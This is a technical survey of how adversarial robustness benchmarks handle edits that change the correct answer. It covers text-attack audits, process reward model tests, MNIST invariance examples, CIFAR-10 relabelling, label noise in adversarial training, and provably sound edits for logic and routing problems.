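Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each to ten judges, who rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example,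 TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive, which may well be correct for the new sentence.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" used further human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. It also added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets, from at least 85% to under 15%. The drop doesn't measure how many labels had been wrong, because strict limits also exclude good edits, and an edit can change the meaning without changing the sentiment.

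A threshold worked acceptably here because the attack could only swap words, and the word vectors came from a method designed to place words with opposite meanings far apart. Most of the filtering came from this word-level limit. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the stricter attack succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the word limit and 22.9% without the sentence limit.

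Wang and colleagues used human readers to filter Adversarial GLUE. Five trained annotators labelled each candidate, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. In their summary, they write that around 90% of the attacks' output changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their breakdown implies a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the candidates, partly for changing more than 15% of the words and partly for failing to fool two other models. Failure to fool those models is unrelated to whether the label is correct.

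Of the edits that passed the automatic checks, annotators disagreed too much on 30% to 40% and agreed on a different label for a further 20% to 30%. So people rejected at least half of these edits.

The largest of the three audits measured label preservation directly. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, collected 1.5 million successful attacks by 12 methods on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language. They had five workers rate each of 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic it was, and counted the label as preserved if the median fell on the original side of the midpoint. (For neutral texts, the median had to be exactly 3.)

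Overall, 67.6% of the original labels were still correct after the attacks. The rate was about 81% on each of the three abuse datasets but only 48% to 52% on the sentiment datasets. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic" and counted as a success because the classifier's output changed to "positive", even though that was the correct label for the new text.

The half of the sentiment texts that lost their label in this audit includes some that became unclear rather than reversed, because a median rating of exactly 3 counts as a lost label when the original was positive or negative. The results look better than those of Morris and colleagues partly because the workers judged only the label and not the whole meaning.

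### Same meaning, same answer, same reasoning

The 2026 EST-PRM audit examines process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a worked solution and help train language models to reason. Shihab and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and introduced an error into half of them. They then edited the solutions in ways that were meant not to change whether each one was correct. If the edits work as intended, any change in a process reward model's score is a fault in the model.

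To test the assumption, three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing checked a sample of 500 edited solutions. They didn't know the type of edit or how the graders had scored it. They judged separately whether the final answer was the same and whether the reasoning was still valid, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

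| Edit | Final answer preserved | Reasoning preserved | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step inflation (adding restatements) | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordering steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Adding confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

An edit was invalid if it failed either check. In every row, the invalid rate equals the share of solutions with broken reasoning, so every solution that no longer had the right answer must also have had broken reasoning. The difference between the first two columns is therefore the share of solutions that kept the right answer but no longer reached it validly, which is 5.4% for reordering.

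Those solutions would be acceptable for a model that outputs only a final answer, but not for one that grades steps. If a solution uses a variable before defining it, a good grader should lower its score, but the test would count the lower score as a fault because the final answer hasn't changed.

Shihab and colleagues removed unreadable outputs and the edits that failed the human check, which left 4,687 of the 5,000 solutions. The human check can account for at most about 57 of the 313 removed solutions, even if all 500 sampled solutions were reordered ones, which had the highest invalid rate. If the sample is representative and no other filter caught the rest, around 500 of the remaining solutions have an invalid reordered version.

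This check matters most for the reordering result. The scores of one grader, Math-Shepherd, had a correlation of 0.381 with the correctness of the solutions, and reordering reduced that correlation by 0.152. Some of the reduction could be justified, since reordering can break a solution's reasoning. But Math-Shepherd's average score rose slightly, which broken reasoning does not explain well.

The result on step inflation is on firmer ground, because a short calculation explains how it can happen. Suppose a grader averages its scores over k steps, with mean r, and someone adds m restatements with mean s. The overall score then changes by

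m(s − r)/(k + m)

If a solution's four steps average 0.6 and two added restatements average 0.9, the mean score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 even though the solution is no better. Scores from the grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM rose by more than 10% on 47.6% of the inflated solutions. Only 3.6% of the edits were invalid, far too few to explain those increases.

Meaning is separate from both the answer and the reasoning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task to tell modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer but not the meaning. The table lists this example with the earlier ones.

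| Edit | Same meaning | Same final answer | Same valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" becomes "wherefore" in a task about the age of the English | yes | no | does not apply |
| A word problem gains the weight of the marbles | no | yes | yes |
| 7 marbles become 9 | no | no | yes, with new numbers |
| A worked solution uses a variable before defining it | largely | yes | no |

The property an evaluator needs depends on the target. A sentiment label or a numerical answer requires the second property, and a grade for a chain of steps requires the third.

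The wording of the question matters when people check labels. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how similar two texts are, because readers tend to rate texts that share many words as similar even when the meanings differ. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, showed readers both texts when asking about paraphrase, but only the edited text when asking about sentiment. Readers rated TextFooler's output best as a paraphrase, but another attack better preserved the sentiment. An evaluator who asked only about similarity would have chosen the wrong attack for a label-preserving test.

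### When the readers disagree

Readers may disagree because an edit made the text ambiguous, because the original was already ambiguous, or because some of them were careless. Mixing in unedited texts helps to tell these causes apart. If readers disagree as much about the originals as about the edited texts, the edits aren't causing the disagreement. Xu and colleagues included 50 unedited texts and used control questions to remove inattentive workers.

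Annotators also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". In an early test by Xu and colleagues, annotators agreed with the original sentiment on 12% of one attack's output, disagreed on 8%, and couldn't judge the other 80%. If they had had to choose between positive and negative, most of the labels would have been guesses.

The voting rule sets how much readers can disagree about an item before it is rejected. A majority of three readers can pass an item by two votes to one, and the median of five that Asthana and colleagues used can pass one by three to two. Both items would fail under Adversarial GLUE's rule, which requires four of five readers to agree. Even under that rule, a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority on only 87% of the sentiment items kept from automatic attacks. Since the rule allows at most one dissenter per item, about two thirds of those items must have had one.

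If readers agree on a new label, the evaluator can move the item to a task-preserving test and score it against that label. Adversarial GLUE instead discards such items, which fits its aim.

If the readers are split, nobody has established a correct answer, and the evaluator should leave the item out of the main score rather than use the old label. In mathematics, the evaluator should work out the answer again, by hand or with a solver, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how many readers chose it. For a matter of judgement such as sentiment, the evaluator can report the split items separately or compare the model's probabilities with the share of readers who chose each label, though five readers give only a rough estimate of those shares.

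The evaluator should also report how many items were left out and how much they could change the measured accuracy. Suppose readers settle the label of 800 out of 1,000 edited texts and the model is right on 640 of those, or 80%. Depending on how many of the other 200 it gets right, its accuracy on the full set could be from 64% to 84%.

These counts are most useful when broken down by type of edit, because some types lead to more exclusions than others. In Adversarial GLUE's sentiment task, annotators agreed far more about texts with deliberate typos than about texts with substituted words. The finished test set contains 933 typo items and between 324 and 496 items for each of the other word-level attacks, so typos have the most weight in an overall score for word-level attacks.

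## What happens to scores when an outdated label is kept

When an evaluator keeps labels that the edits have made wrong, the effect on the score depends on how many correct answers changed and whether the model's answers changed with them.

### The size and direction of the error

Let q be the share of edited items whose correct answer changed. Among those items, let s be the share on which the model gives the old answer and a the share on which it gives the new one. (The two can add up to less than 1, because the model may give some third answer.) Let u be the model's accuracy on the items whose correct answer stayed the same. Then

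true accuracy = (1 − q)u + qa

accuracy with inherited targets = (1 − q)u + qs

and the inherited targets overstate accuracy by the difference, q(s − a). The items with unchanged answers add the same amount to both lines, so they cancel.

A perfect model always gives the new answer, so a = 1 and s = 0, and it scores only 1 − q. A model that was right on every original and never changes its answer scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 1 − q. Inherited targets therefore reward original-answer retention (giving the old answer after an edit has changed the correct one).

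Keeping outdated labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 200 of 1,000 edits change the correct answer, and models A and B are each right on 720 of the other 800. On the 200 changed items, A gives the new answer 160 times and the old one 20 times, while B gives the new answer 20 times and the old one 180 times. Their true accuracies are 88% for A and 74% for B. Scored against the old labels, A gets 74% and B gets 90%.

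Since s − a lies between −1 and 1, the error is at most q. If 2% of the correct answers changed, each score is within two percentage points of its true value, though the gap between two models' scores could be off by up to four.

### Sensitivity and invariance

The best-known study of this error is by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call the source of correct answers a labelling oracle, O, which in their experiments is a group of people. The oracle assigns each input a class, or the symbol ⊥ if the input doesn't belong to any class. Starting from an input x that the model f gets right, they define two kinds of adversarial example within a distance ε:

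Sensitivity: f(x') ≠ f(x)

Invariance: f(x') = f(x), while O(x') ≠ O(x) and O(x') ≠ ⊥

The definition of a sensitivity adversarial example, the familiar kind, relies only on a limit on the perturbation's size to keep the correct answer the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not.

Tramèr and colleagues took the second idea from Jacobsen and colleagues and added a limit on the size of the edit. They did this because, without a limit, an ordinary picture of another digit that the model misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance example for every 8.

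### Why no single distance limit works

Pixel distance is often a poor guide to whether people would give two images the same label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise that changed the original photograph by exactly the same distance. The noise was barely visible, but any limit on pixel distance that allows it also allows the pineapple.

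A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. When a distance is misaligned, any choice of ε, the limit on edit size, can lead to errors. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest edit that changes the class of x. If ε is no larger than ε*(x), the limit can exclude larger edits that preserve the label, and the model may fail on them. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the limit allows an edit that changes the label, and a model trained to keep its answer for all edits within the limit will get that edit wrong.

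Constructing an aligned distance, one that places every input closer to inputs of its own class than to those of any other class, is provably as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, a classifier can store one labelled example of each class and assign any new input the label of the nearest example, which always belongs to the correct class. Ten labelled examples, one per digit, would therefore be enough to classify every digit perfectly. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes.

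This result rules out a shortcut that admits all label-preserving edits and no others, but a cautious limit below ε*(x) that misses some of them is still possible.

### Forty people and a certified model

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. For each test digit, a program searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then adjusted the brightness of the original's pixels to be closer to that image, changing each by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program edited 100 digits this way, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand.

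Tramèr and colleagues had forty people each label 100 digits, half of them unedited. They were unanimous on 98 of the study's 100 unedited digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit. This happened for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the hand-made ones.

They then tested a model whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no edit of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its prediction away from the original label. On the 100 automatic edits, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made edits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

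The gap between 96% and 63% is the error q(s − a). With q = 0.37, s − a = 0.33/0.37 ≈ 0.89, so the model must have given the old answer on at least 33 of the 37 changed digits. This q is approximate, because the 70% rule leaves out digits for which a smaller share of readers preferred a new label, while the researchers used the most common label to sort the edits for scoring. But because the model departed from the old label on only four digits, a 33-point gap requires q to be between 0.33 and 0.41.

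The result on the hand-made edits matches the formula's value for a model that never changes its answer. If the edits change 88% of the correct answers, such a model is right on the remaining 12%.

The developers' proof is valid, but it shows only that the model's answers are stable. For each certified digit, the model will give the old answer after every permitted edit, even one that turns the digit into a different one. If people can change 88% of test digits in this way within the limit, as the hand-made sample suggests, and 87% are certified, then at least 75% are both certified and changeable (0.88 + 0.87 − 1). The model will misclassify some permitted edit of each of these digits, so its accuracy under the error-region definition is at most 25%.

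The ranking of other models reversed, as the formula predicts. The table gives results for a limit of 0.3 per pixel. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a defence that compares the input with a learned model of each digit.

| Model | Matches the old label under attack | Matches the human label on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
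| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The columns use different images. The attacks in the middle column were designed to change each model's answer, whereas the right-hand column covers only edits that changed the human label, and there were few of these at this limit. An ordinary attack defeats the undefended model every time, so it isn't the best of the four. But an evaluator who looked only at the middle column would miss that the two highest-scoring models failed on every changed digit.

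Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why ordinary test data didn't expose this fault. The correct answer depends only on a feature x₁, which is −1/2 or 1/2. A second feature, x₂, is −1 or 1 and has little to do with the answer in general, but in a tidied dataset it might match the answer 99% of the time. A classifier that reads only x₂ is then 99% accurate, and no edit smaller than 1 can change its output. But an edit slightly larger than 1/2 can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the correct answer. If edits are limited to 0.99, the classifier still scores 99% against the old labels, even though an adversary can make it wrong on every input.

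One such feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 but is of little use for recognizing handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large edits still did worse than the undefended model.

### When people agree with the model's new answer

Inherited targets can also make a model look worse than it is. This happens when a exceeds s, because the model loses points for following the change in the correct answer.

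Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found images whose original label no longer fit among CIFAR-10 photographs attacked within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. Their model gave the original label for 7,371 of 10,000 attacked images, a record score of 73.71% at the time. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the other 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images.

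The model and most of the people gave the same new answer on about 284 (39%) of the invalid images. The rest showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images, which raised the model's score to 79.49%. An evaluator who recomputed targets would count the 284 as correct and remove only the 443 unclear ones, for a score of 7,655 out of 9,557, or about 80%.

The error has the opposite sign from the one on the digits because the two studies chose their edits differently. Tramèr and colleagues looked for edits that changed what people saw, whatever the model did. The CIFAR-10 attack searched for edits that changed the model's answer, and one way to change a fairly robust model's answer is to make the picture look like something else. Nobody relabelled the 7,371 images on which the model kept the original answer, so the study couldn't detect cases where that answer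 was no longer correct.

Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would read all of those correctly, and so estimated average human accuracy against the old labels at 90.46%. Their projections of how robustness grows with model size and training data also levelled off near 90%, which they take as support for such a limit.

The agreement is suggestive, but the human estimate is rough. All three readers belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the clean versions, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of the invalid images may have been unclear before the attack. The limit also depends on the model as well as on CIFAR-10, because the attack made these images to fool one particular model and would make different ones for another.

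*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at the same limit, including a house that came to look like a road and a sea like a mountain. It reports that the edits "not infrequently" affected people and the model in similar ways, but gives no count. Standard benchmarks count all these cases as successful attacks.

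The 443 unclear images raise a separate problem, because q(s − a) assumes that every edited item still has a correct answer. The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) makes large, visible changes to an image while keeping the model's answer the same, so the edited image may no longer have a correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model gave the original label every time, even when the changes were about as large as the image content. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of those images.

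The second network only stands in for human readers, and Borji's direct test had only five participants. Still, labels carried over from the original images would give the attacked model a score of 100% on pictures that mostly look like coloured noise. Under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, these pictures aren't invariance examples if the oracle's answer is ⊥. The evaluator should leave them out or use them to test whether a model can decline to answer.

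### Inherited targets in training

Adversarial training attacks each training image and then trains the model to give the original label. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that this adds wrong labels to the training data even if the original dataset had none and nobody tampered with it.

They argue that an attack can change the probabilities of the labels without changing the most likely one. Suppose everyone would call a photograph a horse, but after an attack 10% of people would call it a dog. "Horse" is still the best single label, so a majority vote would keep it. But if a training set contains many such images, all labeled "horse", about 10% of the labels are wrong compared with labels drawn from the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues designed SCORE to address the same mismatch.

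Dong and colleagues derive a minimum for the share of wrong labels. They first consider an attacker who knows the true label probabilities and takes one step of size ε to make the original label less likely. The true probabilities change, but the assigned labels still follow the old ones. The average mismatch, minus an allowance for sampling error, gives the bound:

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − Q)(m/L) − (ε²/4)M − √(ln(2/τ)/(2N))

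It holds with probability at least 1 − τ for N training examples. Q is the average true probability of the recorded label on clean images, so 1 − Q measures how ambiguous the data are. L limits how fast the label's probability can change as the image changes, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability near the image.

The first term grows with the attack size ε and with the ambiguity of the data. The second grows with the square of ε, so the bound is highest at ε = (1 − Q)m/(LM) and is no longer positive at twice that value. The theorem therefore establishes label noise only for fairly small attacks on somewhat ambiguous data. It also requires m to be positive, meaning that the probability curves upward in every direction, which may not be true of real images. Another theorem covers attacks that use a trained classifier, but its bound includes extra error terms.

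The experiments offer broader support. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls as training continues, a problem known as robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the old labels and used standard training to fit a model to them. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the model's test error also rose late in training. Test error didn't rise for models trained on the clean images or on images with random noise, even when the noise was as large as 80/255.

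This suggests that the direction of the edit matters as well as its size, which is what label noise would predict. The evidence isn't conclusive, because attacked images differ from noisy ones in other ways and the experiment didn't include human relabelling. Bartoldson and colleagues do show one training attack that turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog.

The remedy is to replace the inherited label with an estimate of the correct probabilities. Dong and colleagues first train a model adversarially and record its probabilities on each attacked image. They soften or sharpen these probabilities with a temperature setting, then mix them with the original label. For CIFAR-10, the mixture was 80% model probabilities and 20% original label. They then train a second model on these mixed labels.

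With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under attack peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%. With the new targets, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, so the drop shrank from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25. The method selects the temperature and mixture that best predict the labels of attacked validation images. If those labels are inherited too, some of the original problem returns. The reported accuracies also use the original labels, so they show that the method reduces overfitting but don't measure how often the models give the correct new answer.

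### Excluding edits that change the label

Chowdhury and Urner kept the old labels correct by shrinking the distance limit around each input. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* instead separates label-preserving edits, which it calls safe, from unsafe ones with a measure that depends on the direction of the edit:

threat of δ at x = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0)/b(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

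A direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and b(x, u) is the distance at which the label first changes. ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far the edit δ moves in that direction. Heavy blur can therefore have a lower threat than a smaller edit towards another class. The paper proves that no edit with a threat of 1 or less changes the true label. Within that limit, q is 0 and a perfect model scores 100%.

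Calculating b exactly requires knowing where the true label changes, which amounts to knowing the task mapping. The practical version uses the directions from x to 50 representative training images from every other class and places the boundary halfway to each image. This is easy to compute, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The paper tested six robust classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, allowing each pixel to change by at most 16/255. Adding the threat limit raised every score. The best model rose from 25% to 32%, and the lowest-scoring, XCiT-L12, rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking a model that reached 13%.

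Any extra restriction makes an attack harder, so those gains don't show how many of the excluded edits had changed the label. The test also ran a standard attack and then scaled the result back to fit the new limit. An attack designed for that limit would probably find more failures.

### Robustness scores and human categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers to test whether a high score against inherited labels is still a sign that a model divides images into classes roughly as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one that was a lion to one classifier and a race car to the other. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

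Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50% because the two in a pair always disagree and exactly one of them matches each person. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the rest, but none did.

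A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, classifiers with higher accuracy under attack didn't tend to agree more with people. The results don't measure q or s, because the pictures weren't edits of labelled photographs and so had no old label to keep. But they do show that a benchmark score based on small edits and inherited labels is a poor guide to whether a model will answer as people would once an image has changed substantially.

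## Ways to compute the new correct answer

When an edit may have changed the correct answer, the evaluator has to work out the new one. Qiu and colleagues write the new target as g(x'), which defines it but doesn't give a way to find it. Evaluators can get it from four main sources, which differ in the resources they require, the edits they can handle and how they go wrong.

| Source of the new target | Cost | Edits covered | Main cause of error |
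|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | a full solution for every edited input, taking anything from milliseconds to years | any edit that leaves a valid problem, if the solver finishes | bugs, or a misread input |
| Formula attached to a template | almost nothing once someone has written the template | new values in the template | a wrong formula, or values it wasn't meant for |
| Known solution carried through the edit | one full solution per original, then a quick check per edit | only edits that meet a proven condition | a wrong starting solution |
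| Human expert | minutes per edit | anything people can judge | mistakes and disagreement |

### Solving every edited problem

Exact solvers work on problems whose answers a program can compute and prove correct. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. In the travelling salesperson problem, the input is a set of cities and the distances between them, and the answer is the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start.

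Exact solving can be slow, and a problem's size is a poor guide to how long it will take. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, searched for small problems that slow down standard solvers. A typical random formula with 200 variables took about 0.01 seconds, but the hardest one they found took 12 seconds even with the fastest of three solvers. Two of their 20-city problems took 8 and 13 seconds, several times as long as a well-known problem with 229 cities. Scheduling 10 jobs on five machines usually took 0.13 seconds, but one such problem took almost four minutes.

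Finding the correct answer to a large routing problem can take a lot of computation. University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* describes the search for the shortest route through 81,998 bars in South Korea, which researchers completed in 2025. The search took three months and about 44 years of processor time. The solver solved a 2,141-stop problem with its default settings.

These solving times add up when an attack tries many edits. If an attack tests 500 edited versions of each of 1,000 formulas, the solver needs about 83 minutes at 0.01 seconds per version, or 69 days at 12 seconds per version.

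Solvers also make mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that clasp, a logic solver, sometimes declared a problem unsatisfiable when it had a solution, and in one case reported the wrong optimum. Two other solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, called satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable and vice versa. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, compared how several solvers behaved on the same formulas and found 43 confirmed bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5. The developers have fixed 40 of them. Not every bug produces a wrong answer, but an evaluator who relies on one solver may not notice those that do.

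If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable and supplies the values, the evaluator can substitute them and check. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, the evaluator needs a proof that a separate program can verify. But even a valid proof may be about the wrong problem. The solver Sundance, for example, ignores the commands that temporarily add and withdraw parts of a problem, so it can prove a statement about different conditions from those in the file. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that the checking program must read the original input itself.

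### Formulas attached to templates

For a word problem built from a template, the evaluator can store the calculation with the text. If someone has *a* marbles and adds *b* more, the formula *a* + *b* gives the correct answer for any new numbers without extra work. Barker and colleagues use the same idea when they replace numbers in arithmetic problems, as do many reasoning tests for language models.

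A template's formula can be correct and still give a nonsensical answer. If someone has 7 marbles and gives away 4, the answer is a − b = 3. Changing the 7 to a 2 gives −2 marbles, so the template also needs a rule that a is at least b. A mistake in the formula is more serious than a single wrong label because it affects every problem generated from the template. The formula also works only for edits that the template's writer planned for. If someone inserts a sentence in which two marbles roll away, a − b no longer gives the correct answer.

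### An attack whose target moves with the input

The evaluator can instead solve each original problem once and prove how certain edits change its solution. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, did this to test neural networks trained on satisfiability and routing problems. Their attack looks for the edited problem on which the model does worst:

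attack loss = maximum over x' of ℓ(f(x'), Y'), where x' ∈ G(x, Y) and Y' = h(x', x, Y)

Here x is the original problem, Y is a known solution to it, G(x, Y) is the set of permitted edits, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how bad the model's answer is. The function h computes the new solution from x, Y and the edited problem. Like the task mapping g, h must return a correct target, but it can require much less computation because it starts from a solved problem.

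Geisler and colleagues use the recomputed target Y' in the formula, so the loss is high only if the model's answer is wrong for the problem it received. If they had kept the original target Y, as the usual image attack does, their search would have favoured edits that change the correct answer.

Geisler and colleagues call a set of permitted edits *sound* if they can give a provably correct solution for every edited problem. The set is also *efficient* if they can find that solution without running a solver on the edited problem. Solving every edited problem from scratch would be sound but not efficient.

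With sound edits, the target is correct regardless of the edit's size, so a size limit only controls how far the test problems may differ from the originals. Sound edits also remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy that arises when a test penalises a model for correctly changing its answer. Geisler and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a solver that is always right has no adversarial risk.

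### Three rules for logical formulas

Geisler and colleagues write each formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause joins several literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

(A or B or not C) and (A or C)

This formula is satisfiable. One solution sets A to true, B to false and C to true, which makes the literals A, ¬B and C true.

*Editing a satisfiable formula.* The evaluator may add or remove any literals as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the known solution makes true. Removing A from the second clause leaves

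(A or B or not C) and (C)

The first clause still contains A and the second still contains C, so the known solution works and the answer is still "satisfiable". Removing A from the first clause instead would leave (B or not C), which is false under the known solution. The rule therefore doesn't allow this change, even though the resulting formula is satisfiable, for instance with A true and B and C false. The rule never allows a change that makes the formula unsatisfiable, but it rejects some changes that would keep it satisfiable because it checks only one solution.

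*Removing literals from an unsatisfiable formula.* The evaluator may remove any literals as long as each clause keeps at least one. Consider

(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A)

The formula (A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A) is unsatisfiable, because the last clause requires A to be false and the other two then require B to be both true and false. Removing a literal keeps the formula unsatisfiable, because it takes away one way of making a clause true. For example, removing B from the first clause leaves (A), which contradicts (not A). Each clause must keep at least one literal, because Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as if it weren't there. If (not A) disappeared, setting A to true would satisfy the other two clauses.

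*Changing clauses in an unsatisfiable formula.* The evaluator may add, remove or alter clauses as long as some group of clauses in the new formula is unsatisfiable. In the example, the formula stays unsatisfiable after adding (B or C) and (not C or D), because the original three clauses still can't all be true.

The evaluator must know the original answer to choose the right rule. Adding a literal to a clause often leaves a satisfiable formula satisfiable, but in the unsatisfiable example, changing (not A) to (not A or B) changes the answer, because setting A and B to true now satisfies the formula.

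All three rules keep the yes-or-no answer fixed, so they produce strict label-preserving perturbations for that output. Geisler and colleagues point out that sound edits can also change the answer. For example, adding the clauses (A) and (not A) to any satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable, so the evaluator knows the new answer without solving the formula.

### Adding a city to a shortest route

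For routing problems, Geisler and colleagues add a city and work out where it belongs on the known shortest route. If the new city Z goes between cities P and Q, the route gets longer by the detour

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

where d is the distance between two cities. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old shortest route. If their detour is strictly smaller than the detour for every other pair of cities, inserting Z between them gives the new shortest route.

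Four cities, P, Q, R and S, lie in that order around a rectangle. PQ and RS have length 8, and QR and SP have length 6, so the diagonals have length 10. The shortest route follows the edge from P to Q, R, S and back to P, for a total of 28.

Now add Z outside the rectangle, 3 units from the midpoint of PQ. Z is 5 units from both P and Q, so the detour for that pair is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. Z is about 9.85 units from R and S, so the next smallest detour, for either diagonal pair, is about 5 + 9.85 − 10 = 4.85. The condition holds, so the new shortest route is P, Z, Q, R, S, with a length of 30.

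The proof compares the old and new shortest lengths, L and L'. Removing Z from the new shortest route and joining its two neighbours gives a route through the old cities, so L' minus the neighbours' detour is at least L. Inserting Z between P and Q in the old shortest route gives a route through all the cities, so L plus the detour for P and Q is at least L'. The detour for Z's neighbours therefore can't exceed the detour for P and Q. Every other pair has a larger detour, so the neighbours must be P and Q.

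The condition covers all pairs, not just neighbours on the old route, because the best new route might visit the old cities in a different order. This makes it stricter than necessary. If Z is at the centre of the rectangle, it is 5 units from every corner. The detour is still 2 for P and Q, but it is also 2 for R and S, and 0 for the diagonal pairs. The condition fails, although inserting Z between P and Q does give a shortest route. (Geisler and colleagues prove that on a flat map the evaluator can ignore some pairs, including these diagonals, but the tie with R and S would still rule the edit out.)

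An evaluator can add several cities in turn, checking each against all the earlier ones. The new route is guaranteed to be optimal only if the starting route is. Geisler and colleagues describe their starting routes, which came from the solver Concorde, as near-optimal. If the starting route is longer than the true optimum by some amount, the inequalities above imply that the new route exceeds the new optimum by at most the same amount.

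### One edit, several possible outputs

Whether adding the city outside the rectangle preserves the label depends on what the model has to output.

| Question | Answer for four cities | Answer with Z added | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route no longer than 29? | yes | no | label-updating |
| Is there a route within a limit reset to 2% above the shortest length? | yes (limit 28.56) | yes (limit 30.6) | strict label-preserving |
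| How long is the shortest route? | 28 | 30 | label-updating |
| Which route is shortest? | P, Q, R, S | P, Z, Q, R, S | label-updating |

For the model that answers yes or no, Geisler and colleagues reset the length limit after each edit, so the correct answer stayed the same even though the shortest route had changed. Knowing that an edit adds a city is therefore not enough to classify it.

Editing a formula can also make a correct solution wrong while leaving the formula satisfiable. When the evaluator removes A from the clause (A or C), the known solution still works, so the formula remains satisfiable. But the original formula had another solution, with A true and B and C both false, which fails after the edit because C now has to be true. The edit preserves the label if the model only has to say whether a solution exists. If the model has to give a solution, the evaluator should check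 it by substituting its values into the edited formula.

### Several equally good answers

The city at the centre of the rectangle also means that the shortest route is not unique. The routes P, Z, Q, R, S and P, Q, R, Z, S both have length 30, and no route is shorter. If the evaluator has stored only the first, a link-by-link comparison would count three of the second route's five links as errors.

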